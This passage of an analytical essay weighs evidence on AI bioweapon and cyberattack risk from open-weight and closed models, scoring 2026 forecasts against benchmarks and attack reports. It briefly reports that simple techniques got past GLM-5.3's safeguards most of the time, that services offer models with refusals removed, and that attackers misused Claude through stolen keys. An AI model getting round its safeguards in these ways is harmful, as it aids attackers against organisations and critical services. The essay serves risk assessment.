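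Dario Amodei's forecast is harder to score. In 2023 he told the US Congress that extrapolating from the models of the time suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing steps in making a biological weapon within two to three years. In Active Site's trial, the models of mid-2025 didn't do this for novices. But Amodei gave no probability, and the trial covered only the start of the period he forecast, which ran into 2026.

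GovAI has since written more cautiously about the evidence. Its *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that models have improved markedly on biological tests, but says that what this means for actual risk to society "remains unclear". GovAI would have had little reason to add this caveat if it only wanted alarming evidence.

### Community and funders

Many people who work on preventing catastrophes from AI know one another, read the same forums and move between the same few organisations. For some of them, especially those who have built careers on the idea that AI could kill millions, caution is probably an identity commitment, as free software is for Debian's members.

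Nobody has measured how common this is. The response to 1a3orn's audit suggests that the pressure to conform isn't overwhelming. The audit appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI, and several people who shared those worries agreed that the studies were weak. The SecureBio employee thanked 1a3orn for it. Still, most of them kept their view of future models, and it is easier to admit that a study is flawed than to give up the conclusion it supported.

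Funding can distort the evidence even if every researcher is honest. A foundation that worries about biological risk will tend to support people who share its worry, and they will decide which questions to study. One person at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy said the funder had hardly ever asked it to work on anything specific. Open Philanthropy also paid for research that found AI to be a minor contributor to biological risk. Both points count against 1a3orn's darker explanation, but a funder that chooses people for their views can influence research without giving them instructions.

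The more practical problem is double counting. If five reports from organisations with the same funder all cite one classroom exercise, a reader may count five pieces of evidence when there is only one.

### A complaint that the experts worry too little

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, makes the opposite charge, that prominent people who warn about AI have neglected open models. Its main example is Amodei's essay of nearly 20,000 words on the coming dangers of AI, which never mentions open models. Another is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about the arrival of AI far more capable than people.

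The post argues that most of Amodei's proposed defences wouldn't work for open models, because they depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If open models stay six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, a dangerous ability that a company has under control today will be available to everyone within about a year.

Kokotajlo had replied to an earlier version of this complaint. He wasn't confident, but he expected that by the time an open model became dangerous enough, much stronger closed systems would be helping governments find and stop terrorists. The post objects that this would require worldwide surveillance of open-model users, which *AI 2027* never mentions and no government could set up in time.

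The post is right that a plan to control dangerous AI is incomplete if it works only for closed models. But Kokotajlo had considered this risk and thought it small, so its absence from his essay doesn't show that he underestimated it. The post doesn't give its own probability to compare with his. Its claim that the danger of biological weapons already exists "in an early form" relies mainly on tests of models working alone. Active Site's trial, published the same month, found that the ability measured by such tests didn't give novices a clear advantage in a laboratory.

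Its writer calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods, opposes regulating open AI for now, and fears that a small elite will control closed models. Someone with those commitments would find it convenient to think the risk is small, so the writer also doesn't fit the idea that people's estimates simply follow their loyalties.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The best-known accusation against the cautious side is that closed companies exaggerate danger to get rules that hurt their competitors. David Sacks, critics on r/LocalLLaMA and a commentator in Fortune have made versions of it.

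These companies have a commercial interest in restrictions on open weights. But evidence that AI helps people make weapons can hurt closed models too, since it may lead to delays, expensive safeguards or government orders. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, and Amazon reported that its own model had helped with radiological attacks, though only after fixing the problem. Amodei's long essay doesn't discuss open models, which would be surprising if he mainly wanted to damage open competitors.

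A warning can bring a company benefits, such as publicity or a reputation for responsibility, so even one that seems to go against its interests may not be sincere. How much a warning should change our minds depends on how likely the company would have been to give it if there were no danger. The table assumes we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous before its developer or a competitor issues a warning. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

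| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is harmless | Our estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that always warns | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| A company that gains by warning | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| A company that loses by warning | 60% | 10% | 60% |

A company's motive can make its warning nearly worthless as evidence, but even in the first row our estimate doesn't fall below 20 per cent, so it is a mistake to treat a self-interested warning as a sign that a model is safe. The motive is a reason to check the claim, by asking for the data or having someone else repeat the test, but it can't refute the claim.

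Reassurance from companies that profit from open weights should be treated the same way. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) introduced the company's first open-weight model. Reflection AI had run a trial with 20 participants and concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gave them material help with biological weapons. A trial that small could easily miss a moderate effect, and the company wanted to release the model. These are good reasons for an independent group to repeat the trial with more people, but they aren't evidence that Beam is dangerous.

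## Cyberattacks in 2026 as a test of both sides' forecasts

In 2026 open-weight models became good enough at hacking that advocates of openness and advocates of caution both made forecasts that events could contradict within months. Cyberattacks happen every day, whereas attacks with biological weapons are so rare that it may take decades to learn who judged their risk correctly.

### How far open models trailed closed ones

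The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Defenders who can use the best closed models now have roughly 4 to 7 months to repair their systems before anyone can download a model of similar ability.

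AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others suited to someone with ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which it thought would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only about as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gave this result less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Nobody was defending the networks, either, so a model that does well on them might fail against a well-protected company.

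Open models were also cheaper to run. One run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Price matters to a criminal who wants to try thousands of targets. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that security researchers feared GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking dramatically cheaper.

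*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also rated the model's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, and well below those of the strongest closed models. One of CAISI's tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack it can build on each. Open models improved quickly on this test over the summer.

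| Model | Month in 2026 | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Closed | 57.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Open | 21.4% |
| Kimi K3 | July | Open | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Open | 54.4% |

CAISI tested the first three models and Z.ai published the score for GLM-5.3, so the comparison is rough. But the Donweb blog's *GLM-5.3* reports a similar result, with GLM-5.3 building working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

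Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, but he didn't specify how he measured the gap. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos Preview four months after Anthropic announced it, which suggests a shorter gap than Amodei's. But using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several tests, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier, which is within Amodei's range.

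### What people predicted in April

When Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview on 7 April, it warned that abilities like the model's would soon spread, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". Two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers previously unknown flaws in nearly all software, and that it "would be chaos". On 10 April Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

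None of the three gave a probability or a date in the passages that people later argued about. Chmura (2026) was more specific in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Writing on 28 April, she expected that "over the next months" attackers would exploit more known flaws that users hadn't yet repaired. She thought this would raise the risk of large data breaches and of disruption to critical services. She didn't say how large an increase in such attacks would confirm her forecast.

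Others thought the danger came from the large number of badly protected organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicted a dramatic rise in attacks in the near future. Many organisations spend little on security because they assume nobody has much reason to attack them, but AI makes even small targets worth attacking. The paper predicted that these organisations would spend more only after suffering substantial damage. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, thought that widespread flaws might again cause most incidents, as in January 2003, when a program called SQL Slammer spread across the internet and the bank where he worked disconnected from it for a week to make repairs.

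### The case for giving everyone access

Joshua Saxe, who writes a newsletter on AI and computer security, disagreed with most of these warnings. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), he argued on 1 July that defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, because they are more numerous, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can look for flaws before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation they choose, he wrote, so AI adds less to what they can do. He also pointed out that several years of access to AI tools for deceiving people had not transformed attackers' operations.

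Saxe wanted companies to offer their best closed models widely, with monitoring, so that defenders could use them. He also wanted American companies to release stronger open models. He thought the danger of most Western businesses running Chinese models on their own computers would dramatically outweigh the danger of attackers using American ones. He gave no figures for either danger, so readers can't check the comparison.

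Saxe's argument about defenders also depends on how fast they act. A hospital may have good reason to use AI to find its weak points and still not do it for years, because it has no staff to spare. Saxe acknowledged that who adopts the technology, and how fast, is what matters. He expected defenders to move quickly because they were already losing, whereas *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* expected many of them to wait until they had been hurt. More testing of models wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how defenders will behave.

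In another post, *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe argued that a model that is very good at finding new flaws would not cause a sudden jump in attacks, because most attackers don't need new flaws. They get in through stolen passwords and flaws that are already public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) later came close to agreeing. It called the large-scale development of new exploits a danger but said that the risk was more pronounced across the whole course of an attack, where AI lets people work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

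Yet about a week after GLM-5.2 came out in June, Saxe had published *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He explained that attackers who use a closed model risk exposure because the developer records their requests. With GLM-5.2, they could work in private on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Saxe expected a black market in access to such models and thought attackers would probably automate much of their work "this year".

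That also answered an objection Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, had made after the Mythos announcement. As 4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarises it, Lambert argued that people can't match a closed model's effectiveness just by downloading weights, because they also need computers and other tools. A teenager couldn't afford eight H200s, but an established criminal group could, and it could also rent out access to others.

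Saxe's two posts are compatible. In both he wanted to get AI to defenders quickly, and a person can expect an emergency while observing that it hasn't arrived. But on 1 July he also wrote that "the sky is not falling". Readers couldn't have worked out from either post how many more attacks he expected by December.

### What happened in the autumn

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. A month later, Fasano and colleagues reported for Anthropic that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They warned about what attackers could now do but didn't predict how much damage would follow.

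In the week of 19 October, so many people disclosed critical flaws in widely used software that the month became known as "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described the week as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He added that the Wall Street Journal had found emergency response teams under strain.

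A disclosed flaw isn't an attack, however. Disclosure makes users safer if a defender finds the flaw and they install the repair in time, but attackers can also use the announcement to find the flaw and build a working exploit first. The October disclosures therefore show that people were finding many more serious flaws, which both Saxe and Mowshowitz would have expected, but not whether attackers or defenders were gaining.

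A month later, on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. It found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

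On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Targeting a power company brings attackers closer to the kind of harm that the April warnings were about, even if it does not cut off the power.

The NCSC's findings fit Chmura's forecast fairly well. Organisations with good security fix known flaws promptly, so if good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, many of the attacks probably exploited known flaws. The findings also fit the prediction that badly defended organisations would suffer most. So far, they are evidence against the idea that open models would mainly help attackers break into well-defended systems in new ways.

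The cyberattacks of 2026 give mixed support to the claim that public models help defenders. Kapoor and colleagues hadn't expected better models to change the balance between attack and defence much, and in a sense they were right, since the old defences still worked. But attacks became cheaper faster than organisations adopted those defences.

### Which models attackers used

To judge the risk of open weights, we need to know how many of these attacks would have happened without open weights. This number is difficult to estimate because the evidence covers several kinds of AI.

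| Evidence | Period | AI involved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misuse cases | December 2025 to August 2026 | Closed Claude models, sometimes through stolen access keys |
| NCSC report | Since September 2026 | Cheap open models, and resold access to models |
| Japanese breach reports | First 16 days of October 2026 | AI suspected in many cases |
| FBI warning | Since at least October 2026 | "AI-enabled" campaigns |

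In Anthropic's cases, the attackers used a closed model. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another case, criminals stole an access key from one victim's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

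These cases contradict part of Saxe's argument. He had written that attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where specialist teams would be watching for them. Some relied on them to run whole operations. But the monitoring he praised eventually worked, since Anthropic found the attackers and cut them off. Anthropic can only see what people do with its own models, so we can't tell from its report whether attackers use closed models more than open ones.

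The NCSC's report is better evidence that open models contributed, because the agency named them among the tools attackers were using. It also named resold access, and CyberScoop's account doesn't say how much of the rise came from each. That split matters for marginal risk. If a criminal who uses an open model would otherwise have bought access to a closed one, the open model adds only the help the closed one would have refused and the attacks its developer would have stopped after noticing him.

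The rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, which suggests a link. But GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had also come out that summer, attackers' automated tools were improving, and the trade in stolen access continued. In early October the Donweb blog noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, but this is weak evidence against its involvement because attackers can run the model in private.

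For the Japanese figures, even the involvement of AI is uncertain. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, which is at least about eight times the earlier rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but one widespread flaw could also explain the increase, as could a breach at a single supplier whose customers each filed a report.

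Saxe's prediction of a black market came partly true. The NCSC found people illicitly reselling access to models, but Saxe had expected the trade to be in open models, and some companies were already selling that kind of access openly. The notes to *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast recorded with Florian Brand, link to two services that offer models with their refusals removed.

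### Lambert asks whether he was wrong

On 6 October Lambert wrote that if someone had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". He expected a clear increase in security incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level of ability, and that after more than a month there was little public evidence that much had changed. He said the people warning about open weights had effectively predicted that current models would cripple the internet's defences, and that they were "set up to be wrong".

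Less than six weeks is too short for such a test. Suppose a pessimist put the chance of a disaster within a year of GLM-5.3's release at 60 per cent, spread evenly over the year. She would have put the chance of one in the first six weeks at only about 7 per cent. Six weeks without a disaster would hardly have changed her forecast, and Lambert shouldn't have treated them as strong evidence against it.

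Lambert was also comparing two different situations. The April warnings were about attackers getting Mythos when almost nobody had prepared. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months through Project Glasswing and, according to Fasano and colleagues, had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If the autumn was milder than people had feared, that head start may be part of the reason. But it was far from sufficient, because important software still contained critical flaws in October. We can't infer from either fact what would have happened if attackers had got Mythos in April.

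After the October disclosures, Lambert and Brand asked on their 25 October podcast whether they had been wrong. Five days later, Lambert reviewed the April forecasts and his own. He wrote that he largely stood by his earlier post but was "nervous about it", and reminded readers that he wasn't a security expert.

He still held that finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm. His example was a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on the Firefox browser. The attack could have had serious consequences, but a criminal would still have needed to deliver it to victims. He read the strain on response teams as a sign that the system was working. He also gave little weight to a suspected theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that week, because that industry had suffered large thefts long before then.

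He mainly changed his description of the outcome. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He wrote that he should have been more specific, and gave more credit to people in AI safety who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He called Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable than the others, though he thought the chaos had so far affected only companies that run large digital products.

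Lambert deserves credit for reopening the question in public within a month, after years of defending open models and before the NCSC and the FBI had issued their warnings. Someone determined to protect a belief central to their identity could easily have justified waiting. The NCSC later found that attacks had become faster and cheaper but not new in kind, which also fits the acceleration he predicted on 6 October.

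His scoring was less careful. He justified his summary of the other side by saying that a warning should be judged by how people hear it, whatever its exact words. This let him test a stronger claim than some of his opponents had made. Anthropic had said the fallout "could" be severe, which isn't a prediction that current open models would cripple anything. He also didn't define "fine" until after the October disclosures, when he already knew what the definition had to cover.

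### How "fine" and "disaster" can both be right

Lambert admitted that "fine" suits people who already expected AI to bring difficulties but understates the problem for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. If so, two people can agree about every attack that autumn and still disagree about whether he was right.

The word "disaster" is no better a test, because both sides can fit events to their forecasts. Someone who believes Wiblin was right can point to the overworked response teams and the attacks on critical infrastructure. If someone objects that the power stayed on, the believer can say that Wiblin was talking about April, or that the worst is still to come. An advocate of openness can say that more attacks are the acceleration Lambert expected, and can blame a terrible month on closed models, lazy administrators or ordinary criminals.

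Such replies may be correct, but people choose them after the event, and an outsider can't tell an honest clarification from a biased one when the original forecast was compatible with both. Anthropic avoided this problem in September by making a narrower claim, about the capabilities available to attackers. Others can test that claim by running the model, but it doesn't establish how much harm to expect.

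### Forecasts that could have failed

A testable forecast would have named an event anyone could recognise, a deadline and a probability. The thresholds below are examples, and each would have been easy to write down in April.

| What people claimed | A version that events could contradict |
|---|---|
| A model like Mythos in the wrong hands would be a disaster | Within a year of the release of open weights that score at least 50 per cent on ExploitBench, attackers using such a model will shut down a power, hospital or payment system serving a million people for three days |
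| It would be fine | No such shutdown will happen, and total losses from cyberattacks will be less than double the previous year's |
| Wide access helps defenders more | For most critical flaws disclosed that year, the majority of affected systems will have the repair before the first known attack |

The forecasters should also have agreed on who would decide which model an attacker had used. For each serious case, investigators could record whether they had evidence of an open model, evidence of stolen or resold access to a closed one, or only a suspicion that AI was involved. Without such records, we can learn little about open weights from a rise in attacks. Anyone making a forecast about shutdowns would also need to say how to treat cases in which nobody can identify the model, which may be most of them.

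The April forecasts needed to distinguish an immediate leak of the weights from a case where they became public after defenders had worked with the model for four months. Wiblin and Lambert could each have given a probability of disaster for each case, and the difference would have shown how much they thought the delay would reduce the risk. Only the forecast for the later case could have been tested, because nobody released Mythos in April.

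Even when forecasts of rare events are well stated, it takes a long time to tell which forecasters are good. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives the shutdown in the table a 40 per cent chance, an advocate of openness gives it 5 per cent, and we trust them equally at first. If the shutdown happens, our confidence that the cautious forecaster had the better estimate should rise from 50 to 89 per cent. If it doesn't, our confidence should fall only to 39 per cent. Forecasters could get a faster answer by adding questions about more common events, such as how many hospitals will report a break-in by March, or how many days attackers will take to exploit a typical newly disclosed flaw.
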